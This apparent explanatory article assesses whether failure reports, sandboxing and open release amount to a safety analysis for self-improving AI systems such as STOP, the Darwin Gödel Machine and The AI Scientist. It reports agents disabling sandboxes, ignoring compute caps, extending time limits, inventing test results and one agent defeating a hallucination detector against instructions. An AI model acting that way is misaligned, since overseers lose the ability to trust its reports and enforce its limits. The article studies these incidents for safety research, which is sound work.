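# Risk Documentation, Sandboxing and Open Release as Safety Practice in Self-Improving AI Research

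## Self-improving AI research and its usual safety measures

Research on self-improving AI studies systems that change their own code or model and keep the changes that raise a measured score. Published examples include the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and Hyperagents (2026). Researchers who publish such systems usually take three safety measures: they report some of the failures they saw, run the system in an isolated environment, and release the code so that others can inspect it.

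The idea of self-improving AI goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more capable machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts that followed. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead. Their system makes a change to itself and then checks its score on a set of tasks. Testing made the research feasible but weakened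 the guarantee, since a test score is evidence only about what the tests cover.

### Foundation models and scaffolds

Present-day AI agents consist of a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large trained model, such as a language model, on which developers build other systems. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. A language model alone takes in text and returns text. The scaffold assembles its input, executes the commands it outputs, stores notes between steps and ends the run.

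Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They define self-improvement as a lasting change to θ or Σ that results from the agent's own activity. A growing conversation does not count, because the agent normally discards it when the task ends. A self-improving agent therefore edits its own scaffold or model and keeps the changes that score better.

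Most published systems of this kind edit Σ and leave θ alone, largely for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues left training a foundation model to future work because it takes a great deal of computing power. They also accessed their models through the providers' online interfaces, which let customers send text but not change the model's parameters. Scaffold edits are faster than retraining and easier to undo, since restoring the old file restores the old agent. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour across all tasks at once. Earlier self-modifying programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, whereas a language model can propose a scaffold change in ordinary language and then write it in Python.

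The choice between editing the scaffold and changing the model's parameters affects safety as well as cost. A reviewer can read a scaffold edit line by line, like any other code change, but can't read a change to billions of parameters that way.

### One loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) comes from researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It starts with one coding agent, a program that reads, writes and runs code. The agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its foundation model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The main test is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real software project and a description of a fault, then checks whether the agent's fix passes the project's tests. The team used a subset that human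 reviewers had found solvable.

One loop runs as follows.

1. A selection routine picks a parent from the archive, the store of all agents kept so far. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, so strong agents that the search has neglected come up often. No agent's chance ever drops to zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark run.
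3. From those logs it proposes one feature to add next. The DGM hands this proposal back to the parent as a problem statement, in the same form as any other coding job.
4. The parent carries out the job on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is a new agent, the child.
5. The child attempts coding tasks. The first ten check that it can still edit a codebase at all, and fifty more follow if it passes. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of those sixty and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
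6. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The DGM discards the others.

The sixth step explains the "Darwin" in the name. Weak agents can be worth keeping, because the line that led to the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents, at loops 4 and 56. When the team removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder.

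After 80 loops, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the first agent. The underlying model stayed fixed, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. Much of it came from ordinary engineering. Later agents could view a file by line range, replace a single string, and use a model to choose the best of several attempts at a task. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account for general readers, adds that agents began to keep a history of what they had tried and why it failed.

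The DGM's score of 50.0% on SWE-bench is now dated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that current models score close to 100%. The DGM's score also probably overstates its ability a little, because the best agent was scored on tasks that had also been used to select it. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on Polyglot, a second benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. Their best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full set, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

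Swapping the model gives better evidence that the gain was real. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. An improved scaffold is therefore portable, at least to some degree. Anyone who has the code can run it with a stronger model, including one that did not exist when the safety checks were done.

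Whether the DGM counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how strictly one defines the term. Here it means a process in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with a control run in which the original agent wrote every modification. Scores in that run rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full DGM's scores kept climbing. This suggests that the better coding agents were also better at modifying agents. The recursion was still limited, because no agent could edit the selection routine or the archive's rules, and the underlying model's abilities capped what any scaffold could achieve.

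Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Others use it for any case in which AI helps improve models, according to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that a modest version has gone on for years, since engineers use one generation of models to write code for the next. The DGM goes further, because no engineer chose its individual edits, but it falls well short of building a new model. Changing how the foundation model is trained would narrow that gap, and both the DGM paper and Sakana AI's account list this as a future direction.

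### In what sense the work is dual-use

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The ethics statement in the DGM paper gives the familiar example of a stronger coding agent, which can help people maintain software but can also help someone write harmful code. In this case, the harm depends on a person misusing the tool.

The same method could also speed up AI development until human oversight falls behind, even if no one uses it maliciously. Zhang and colleagues say this could happen if a benchmark leaves out a property such as robustness, because the score would not penalise losing it, and a flaw could pass from parent to child and grow over many generations. It could also happen if repeated edits make the code too complicated for people to understand.

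The volume of AI-written code adds to the problem. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude, its AI model, writes it. A company in that position can slow to the pace of its reviewers, merge code that no person has read closely, or have AI review the code as well. Anthropic already uses Claude to review proposed changes automatically. Looking back at past failures of claude.ai, the site where people use the model, Anthropic found that this automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible, which makes it useful but far from a replacement for oversight.

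The speed that makes self-improving AI worrying is also its promised benefit. The DGM paper opens with the hope that automating AI research, if done safely, would bring the rewards of AI much sooner. It also points out that the loop could improve whatever its designers choose to score, including safety, and describes an attempt to reduce models' tendency to invent the output of tools they never ran. The method's effectiveness is both the reason to publish it and the reason to worry about it, so there is no separate harmful version that a journal or laboratory could withhold.

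### The three usual measures

Issue documentation means that researchers publish the failures, unwanted behaviour and risks they noticed in their own work, such as the DGM's faked record of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues say they include their safety discussion to raise awareness of self-improving AI and its implications.

Sandboxed testing means running the system in an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and computing resources it can reach. The DGM team say this limits the agents' ability to affect the host computer and so reduces the risk from unintended actions.

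Open release means publishing code, prompts and logs that anyone can download, run and change. According to the DGM paper, the DGM's open release lets others replicate the results exactly and trace every modification.

Risk documentation, sandboxing and open release are ordinary good practice in software research, and their absence would rightly count against a paper. "Darwin Gödel Machine" (2025) also cites the limits of the foundation models of the time as part of the reason its system operated within safe research boundaries.

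Those limits have since moved, and by late 2026 leading laboratories were handing much of their own research to AI. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By August it led about 26% of the company's model research and development. The Associated Press explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The share had been below 1% in February, and none of the measured work ran fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,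 gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a research group's list of its publications, includes a November 2026 test in which none of six leading models did the group's real work tasks to the standard it expects of employees.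 Full automation has not arrived, but a published method for agents that improve agents now has potential users with far more computing power than a university group and far better models to put inside the scaffold.

A safety analysis is a structured account of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, what reduces the risk and what risk remains. A report of observed failures, a sandbox and a public code repository can each contribute to such an account, but whether the three together amount to a safety analysis is a separate question.

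## What an adequate safety analysis has to show

Safety engineers use a standard procedure to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they apply it to both weapons and household appliances. Its terms are general enough to cover an AI experiment. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A self-improving agent that can run shell commands is therefore a hazard even if it has never damaged anything. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

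A list of failures can't replace a list of hazards, because it only covers what went wrong in runs researchers have already done. To find hazards, they have to ask what could go wrong, including in runs that nobody has done yet.

### The steps

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, sets out the procedure in detail. A team first lists hazards by examining the hardware, the software and how people will use the system, from development to disposal, and by consulting accident records from similar systems. The ISO/IEC guide adds foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For a self-improving agent, that would include a stranger downloading the code and switching off the isolation to save time.

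Next, the team traces how each hazard could lead to harm. Suppose an agent is allowed to edit its own file-handling tool. One edit removes the check that keeps the agent inside its working folder. A later agent in the same line inherits the edit and deletes another group's data on the same machine. Writing out the chain shows where a safeguard could break it and which assumptions need testing, such as whether the agent can reach the other group's data. Inheritance makes these chains longer than in ordinary software, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates changes that stay local from changes that affect later behaviour and updates.

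The team then estimates severity and probability. The military standard has four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death or a loss of $10 million or more, while "Negligible" covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost working day. Probability runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and then to "Eliminated". A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard rates High if it is likely to occur sometime in the life of the item, Serious if it is remote and Medium if it is improbable. It never rates Low, so a team can bring the risk below Medium only by eliminating the hazard. Teams should use measured frequencies where they have them and the standard's verbal descriptions of probability otherwise, as a group testing a new kind of agent will usually have to do.

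The preferred safety measure is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, protective devices, alarms, and finally written procedures and training. Under the military standard, a team should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill. Design comes first because, according to the ISO/IEC guide, protection built into a design tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Running a self-improving agent on a machine with no network connection is a design choice, a filter that blocks some addresses is a guard, and a warning in the code repository is an instruction to users. The team then has to check that its chosen measure works.

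Some risk nearly always remains. The team states this residual risk and compares it with a limit, and someone with the authority to accept it does so before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For the higher risk levels, the Department of Defense also requires agreement from a representative of the people exposed.

Setting the limit in advance matters because a team that has seen its results can easily choose a limit that those results meet. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a project in which every rule for accepting an update included a safety condition, and the researchers fixed each condition before the runs it applied to. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that AI companies' thresholds are largely qualitative, and that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" names a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

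Finally, someone independent checks the work, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports and as committees do for some hazardous biology experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a version for laboratories where AI does much of the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. If they can't, work on that piece stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. The auditor checks whether anyone at the laboratory understands the code, rather than whether the code is all right, which seems the right check for code that no person wrote.

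### The safety case

Engineers often present such an analysis as a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the method to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, regulators had mostly checked that operators followed design rules, which critics argued gave developers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system.

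*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to the most capable AI models. A case has an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside testers. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues state that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case.

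Researchers most easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, they might cite an empty network log as evidence that no agent reached the internet during an experiment. The log supports that claim only if the agents could not have edited it and it covered every route available to them. Without an argument for both conditions, the log could be empty because no agent reached the internet or because the log was altered or incomplete.

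In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come to AI from safety engineering and law, criticise a published template in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases mostly ask whether a finished system is safe to deploy, whereas engineers build a case from the start of development. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that its tests are one part of the case. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely approves what a developer had already decided to do. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Safety cases are best treated as a way to expose gaps, though a badly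 made one can hide them.

The criticism about timing applies especially to self-improving agents, because developing them is itself the experiment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that exploring and testing candidate changes can cause harm before the system accepts any update. In the DGM, every child agent has to run before anyone knows whether it is any good.

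Self-modification also makes a safety case's scope hard to define. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, after which the developer would need a new case. The DGM's scaffold changes more than doubled its score in about two weeks. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that safety frameworks schedule reassessment around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. They hypothesize that such rewriting can widen the set of changes an agent can reach while the model stays fixed, and they designed an experiment to test this but did not run it. The DGM's gains are consistent with the hypothesis but do not settle it.

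An adequate analysis therefore has to cover a sequence of agents. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on a pool of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) frame the question as whether safety properties survive repeated updates. They stress that a high score shows an update was useful but does not authorize its wider use. They found plenty of work on screening updates and containing local failures, but little on repairing later versions that had already inherited a fault. A faulty agent in an archive like the DGM's may have many descendants by the time someone notices, and deleting the ancestor leaves them in place. Detecting a fault also does not guarantee its removal. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines improvement loops that keep a detected failure even though a valid alternative is available.

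For AI that does AI research, the most detailed safety case is still a sketch. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company whose research agent might sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges them. The case then needs four claims:

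1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Isolation and resetting support the last claim. The other three concern the agent's honesty, and containment cannot establish them. The team, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because developers had no way to show that a model was not holding back during training. A different approach tries to keep an untrustworthy model under control whatever its aims. Researchers have also published a structure for a safety case based on this approach, but Bodkin and colleagues reported in October 2026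 that nobody had demonstrated one.

### Three risks that need separate answers

Research on self-improving AI can cause harm while the experiment runs, when other people run the released code, and by advancing the field towards systems that nobody can oversee. The people exposed and the evidence needed differ in each case.

Harm during the experiment is the easiest to analyse because the researchers choose the model, the machine and the length of the run, and can stop it. The people exposed are mostly the team, others who share its computers or network, and anyone the agent could contact. The ISO/IEC guide notes that risks are often easier to control in a workplace, where an employer can train people and require protective equipment, than in a home. The same is true of a laboratory compared with the outside world.

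Harm from reuse depends on people whom the researchers will never meet. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for misuse that shows what an analyst would need to know. For each route to harm,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from one success. The risk that AI adds is this figure with the AI minus the figure without it. If a released tool doubled the number of attempts and also doubled their success rate, expected harm would be four times as high. Anterola and colleagues then multiply by a factor for the form of release. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through its provider's online interface. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model, since users can then copy it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The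 values they use are their own illustrative assumptions, and they call the evidence on release conditions the weakest part of their model.

Their formula concerns AI models. Users can pair a released scaffold with a newer model, so an analysis of the scaffold's reuse also has to state which models it covers.

This arithmetic is hard to apply to harm from advancing the field. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to model how automated AI research would lead to harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They instead propose a limit on speed, which a model would cross if it caused AI progress to run at five or more times the trend rate for at least three months. To measure progress, they divide the gain in a company's score on a broad capability index by the time between models. By this measure, Anthropic was improving at about 43.6 points a year when it released Claude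 Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, well below the proposed limit.

Outsiders can check this limit, but it registers an acceleration only after it has happened. It also applies to a company's models, so no single paper could cross it. Some researchers doubt that any sharp line would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. An analysis of a single publication can't be expected to quantify this risk, but it can explain who might use the method, what they would have done without it, and what finding would have persuaded the authors to withhold it.

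### What each measure would need as evidence

Issue documentation, sandboxed testing and open release could each affect any of the three risks. The table lists the evidence that would show a measure reduces a given risk.

| | Harm during the experiment | Harm when others run the code | Harm from advancing the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue documentation** | A hazard list written before the run, and a stated method of searching for failures, with an estimate of how many it misses | Descriptions precise enough for a new user to detect and prevent each failure, with tests on other models | Cases in which a reported failure changed how others built or oversaw such systems |
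| **Sandboxed testing** | A list of everything the agent could reach, deliberate attempts to break out, and logs that would reveal an escape | Tests of the isolation as released, using stronger models, and data on how many users keep it switched on | A reason to think that confining the agent also limits what others can do with the published method |
| **Open release** | Problems that outsiders found early enough to change a run | Estimates of who will run the code and with which models, and of the harm with and without the release | An estimate of how much sooner others will build stronger systems, and how much sooner they will learn to oversee them |

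Some of this evidence is easy to collect. To estimate how many failures a search misses, a team could plant 20 known faults in its logs and have a colleague look for them. If the colleague finds 15, the search misses about a quarter of faults of that kind, and readers can interpret the list of reported failures accordingly. Other entries require data about outside users, such as how many keep the isolation on, which a team can collect only after release, if at all.

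### Is this out of proportion for a small project?

A university group with one benchmark and a two-week experiment has good grounds to object to a safety case requirement. Safety cases come from industries with regulators and specialist staff, and they can be very long. If the worst plausible outcome of the experiment is a wiped disk, months of analysis would take longer than repairing the damage. No accepted template exists either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form. And if specialists at a government institute can't yet complete a strong case for an AI research agent, a rule requiring one would effectively ban academic work, while the research would continue inside companies, where outsiders see less of it.

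Safety engineering already partly answers the question of how much safety work is enough. British regulators ask that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this allows a developer to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The effort required also increases with the hazard. The military standard has a short mandatory core, to which a contract can add tasks, and it uses "level of rigor" to mean how deeply a team must analyse a piece of software.

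A similar approach could work for self-improving AI. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal that reports no working system, ranks typical risk by what the system may change. Changing a single answer is low risk, changing scripts and tools is moderate, and changing the improvement procedure itself is high to very high. The DGM falls between the last two levels, because its agents rewrite their own tools and write the next modification but cannot change the rules for selecting among agents. At that level, a proportionate analysis might take a few pages. It would list the hazards and how each could lead to harm, specify a result that would stop the run, state the remaining risk and who accepted it, and name a reader from outside the team.

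This reply is convincing for harm during the experiment, where a smaller project usually means a smaller hazard. It is weaker for the other two risks, because a large organisation can use a method that a small team wrote. Scaling effort to the hazard also requires a rough estimate of the hazard, and there is no agreed way to estimate harm from advancing the field. Small contributions also add up, so twenty papers could each pass a sensible review and together cause a change that none of the reviewers had considered. It is fair to ask a small team why it thinks its own contribution is minor, but someone who sees all twenty papers, such as a funder or a conference, should assess their combined effect.

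## Failures the authors report in their own systems

A report of failures is more informative if it states how many runs the researchers examined and how they looked for failures. Five publications on self-improving and research-automating agents differ widely in both respects. The Self-Taught Optimizer team measured how often one failure occurred, while the other four publications give examples, general lists of weaknesses, or a statement that nobody saw anything worse.

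### How often STOP's edits dropped the sandbox

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, starts from a short program called an improver. Given another program and a function that scores it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the highest-scoring one. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did this mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4, and only the code around the model changed.

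To find out how often such edits would remove a safety restriction, the team added a sandbox setting to the step that runs and scores each candidate program, and left it switched on. They had the model independently write 10,000 improvements of the same starting improver, and searched each one for code that switches the setting off or executes code directly. They also added a comment to a second version of the starting program, telling the model not to change the setting. The table gives the share of improvements that contained either pattern, with 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true rates that fit the data reasonably well.

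| Starting program | Share with GPT-3.5 | Share with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 0.12% (between 0.07% and 0.21%) | 0.42% (between 0.31% and 0.57%) |
| With the comment | 0.17% (between 0.11% and 0.27%) | 0.46% (between 0.35% and 0.61%) |

GPT-4, the stronger model, produced such code about three and a half times as often as GPT-3.5, and the intervals do not overlap. The warning did not lower the observed rate for either model, and the small increases are within what chance would produce. By a rough calculation, the GPT-4 sample was large enough to rule out that the warning largely solves the problem, but not that it cuts the rate by up to a third.

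The percentages count pieces of text, and no program actually escaped. The search would flag harmless uses of direct execution and miss any way around the sandbox that used neither pattern, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Zelikman and colleagues say that the models of the time disabled the sandbox in simplistic, easily detected ways. The same search might therefore do worse on a stronger model.

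Zelikman and colleagues also read the explanations that came with the code. The comments about removing the sandbox contained reasons such as efficiency and nothing malicious, though the team adds that "intent" is ill-defined for a model. The stated reason matters little for an estimate of risk, because the edit removes the restriction either way.

All 10,000 improvements were first steps from the same starting point, whereas a self-improving system goes on to select among its edits and build on the highest-scoring ones. Selection affected how programs treated STOP's other limits, which capped how often they could call the language model and the scoring function. When the team did not strictly enforce these caps, most early programs still kept to them, but programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. Later versions often left out the written limits for the sake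 of "simplification", and at least one proposed program tried to give itself a larger allowance. The team did not count these cases, but they show that a rare edit can become common if it helps the score. The 0.42% figure does not include this effect.

STOP also produced a case of reward hacking. On one task, a candidate returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring formula gave an accuracy of over 1000%. That error was easy to notice, but a similar fault that raised a score from 60% to 70% would have looked like a real improvement.

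### A small rate over many edits

A rate of 0.42% sounds low, but self-improving agents make a lot of edits. Suppose that each edit has the same probability p of containing such code and that the edits are independent. The chance that n edits in a row are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The main DGM run made 80 agents, one edit each. With STOP's GPT-4 rate,

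1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.29,

or about a 29% chance of at least one case. Taking the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives 22% and 37%. The chance passes one half at about 165 edits.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a real run. The rate comes from GPT-4 revising a short program, while the DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to revise a whole coding agent, and nobody has shown that the figure applies to the DGM. The edits in a lineage are also not independent, since children inherit their parents' faults and selection can make further bad edits more or less likely. The effect of such an edit would also depend on how the system isolates its agents. The 29% is best read as an illustration of how a small risk per edit adds up, not as a forecast for the DGM.

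### Incidents without a count

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and academic collaborators, automates machine learning research. It proposes an idea, edits code to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the preprint that introduced the system, describes several unwanted outcomes and links them to the near absence of sandboxing. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that launched the file again, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Sometimes, when an experiment ran over its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit rather than speed up the code. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

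An agent that is free to change its surroundings without asking can make unwanted changes, but it can also fix mistakes. The team had forgotten to create a results folder in one of the starting templates, and the agent fixed this in every run that went on to produce a paper.

The preprint does not report how often these incidents happened. Its tables cover four models and three research areas, with 616 ideas in total, 317 of which got through their experiments. These totals could have served as a denominator, but the preprint does not link the incidents to those runs or explain how anyone looked for them. As a result, "in some cases" could mean two time limits or fifty.

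The reported incidents may also be the ones that were easy to notice. A machine's owner is likely to notice runaway processes or a full disk. A changed time limit is harder to spot, and a run that finished late with a plausible result might have passed without comment.

### Did the system change its own controls?

In a "bloopers" section of its announcement, Sakana AI reported that the system sometimes tried to raise its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script". Many readers would take this to mean that the AI had rewritten the software meant to control it.

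Critics who went through the released code think something more ordinary happened. In that code, a coding assistant repeatedly edits an experiment script that people wrote as a starting point. A separate program runs the script and enforces the time limit, which the assistant apparently cannot change. The screenshots published with the announcement seem to show edits to the experiment script, the file the system had been told to edit. An earlier version may have kept a time limit in that file. The released instructions do not prohibit changing the limit.

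The critics also have an innocent explanation for the relaunching script. The instructions said that a certain command would run after each change and required every change to use that command's format. A model could easily take this as a request to run the command. The critics see the terabyte of saved files as waste, with no sign that the system was trying to acquire resources.

The critics have the better case about whose code changed. The preprint places the relaunch command in "the experiment file" and lists research by The AI Scientist on its own code as a possible future direction, which would be odd if the system had already been rewriting its controls. However, the critics read the released version of the code, and the time-limit incident seems to come from an earlier one. Without that earlier version and its instructions, nobody outside the team can determine whether the system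 broke a rule or changed a number in a file it was allowed to edit.

The incidents matter for safety even on the innocent reading. If the time limit was in a file that the agent could edit, it wasn't enforced, and it would have failed in the same way whatever the agent was "trying" to do. The processes multiplied and the disk filled up. An analyst can list all of this as hazards without taking a view on motive. The incidents can't support the claim that an AI knowingly broke out of its constraints, though the phrase about its own execution script makes it easy to retell them that way.

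*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account in *Nature* by members of the same team, reports underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations, and refers readers to a supplement for a full analysis of failure modes. Its main text and Methods section do not mention the relaunching script, the storage or the extended time limits, although the Methods do specify a limit of 7,200 seconds per experiment for one version of the system.

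Two members of the team, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, revisited the incidents in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour. The editors gathered 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, including 16 new first-hand accounts, and set out to verify their accuracy. The paper still describes the code that The AI Scientist changed as the system's own execution scripts. The collection is good evidence that similar behaviour appears in varied systems, including game-playing programs, language models and a controller for a fusion reactor. It can't show how often such behaviour occurs, because the editors were looking for surprises and people don't submit anecdotes about runs that went as planned.

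### Invented test results in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM team reports its system's failures more precisely, partly because it published the code changes involved. The DGM's agents sometimes made up test results. When an agent's input had grown very long, the underlying model tended to write out a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything. In one published log, the model reported that six tests had passed and explained what each had verified, though it had run none of them. According to Sakana AI, the invented log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its changes had passed the tests.

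Sakana AI presents the agent's invented log as reward hacking, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination. Hallucination is the better term. Reward hacking raises the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, but the invented log did not raise the agent's score, which depended on benchmark tests that actually ran. The log misled the agent and could have misled any person who relied on it.

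Reward hacking in the strict sense appeared when the team used the DGM to try to fix invented tool use. In a separate run of 150 iterations, they gave each agent three SWE-bench tasks and scored it on whether its logs were free of invented tool use. Agents with clean logs got extra credit for using tools at every step, for a maximum score of 2. To detect invented tool use, the surrounding code put special markers in the log each time a tool was really used. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

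One agent scored 1.67 without tampering with the detection. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting reported tool output when no tool had run. Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications. It had altered the logging that the detector relied on, although the agents had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore had nothing to find, and the model could keep inventing results.

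This is stronger evidence than anything in the dispute over The AI Scientist, because the rule was explicit and the published code change shows the agent breaking it. It also bears directly on self-improvement, since the agent was editing its own scaffold. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and Sakana AI says only that it happened "in some cases". Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents during editing, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. That comparison could have been the most useful result in the appendix, but the team published no counts for either condition.

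### How "no evidence" and a defeated detector can both be true

The main text of the DGM paper reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents, but the appendix describes an agent that disabled a detector against instructions. Read narrowly, the two statements are compatible. An agent that cheats on a test inside a sandbox has harmed nobody, and a code change does not establish malice. The main text also mostly covers the coding experiments, while the cheating happened in a separate run with a different goal. However, the weight of a "no evidence" finding depends on how thorough the search was. Zhang and colleagues say they monitored performance and code changes, but they do not say how many agents anyone inspected or what the inspectors were looking for.

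In a run aimed at a reliability problem, the top-scoring agent got its score by defeating the measurement. This is what a safety reviewer would most want to know, but the paper's main text mentions the run only as a preliminary investigation into countermeasures, and the result appears only in the appendix. Sakana AI was more forthcoming in its article for general readers, which includes an illustration of the incident in the safety section. Yet in the same article, Sakana AI describes the team's reviews as showing changes focused "solely" on coding ability, while the paper's wording is "primarily", which leaves room for exceptions.

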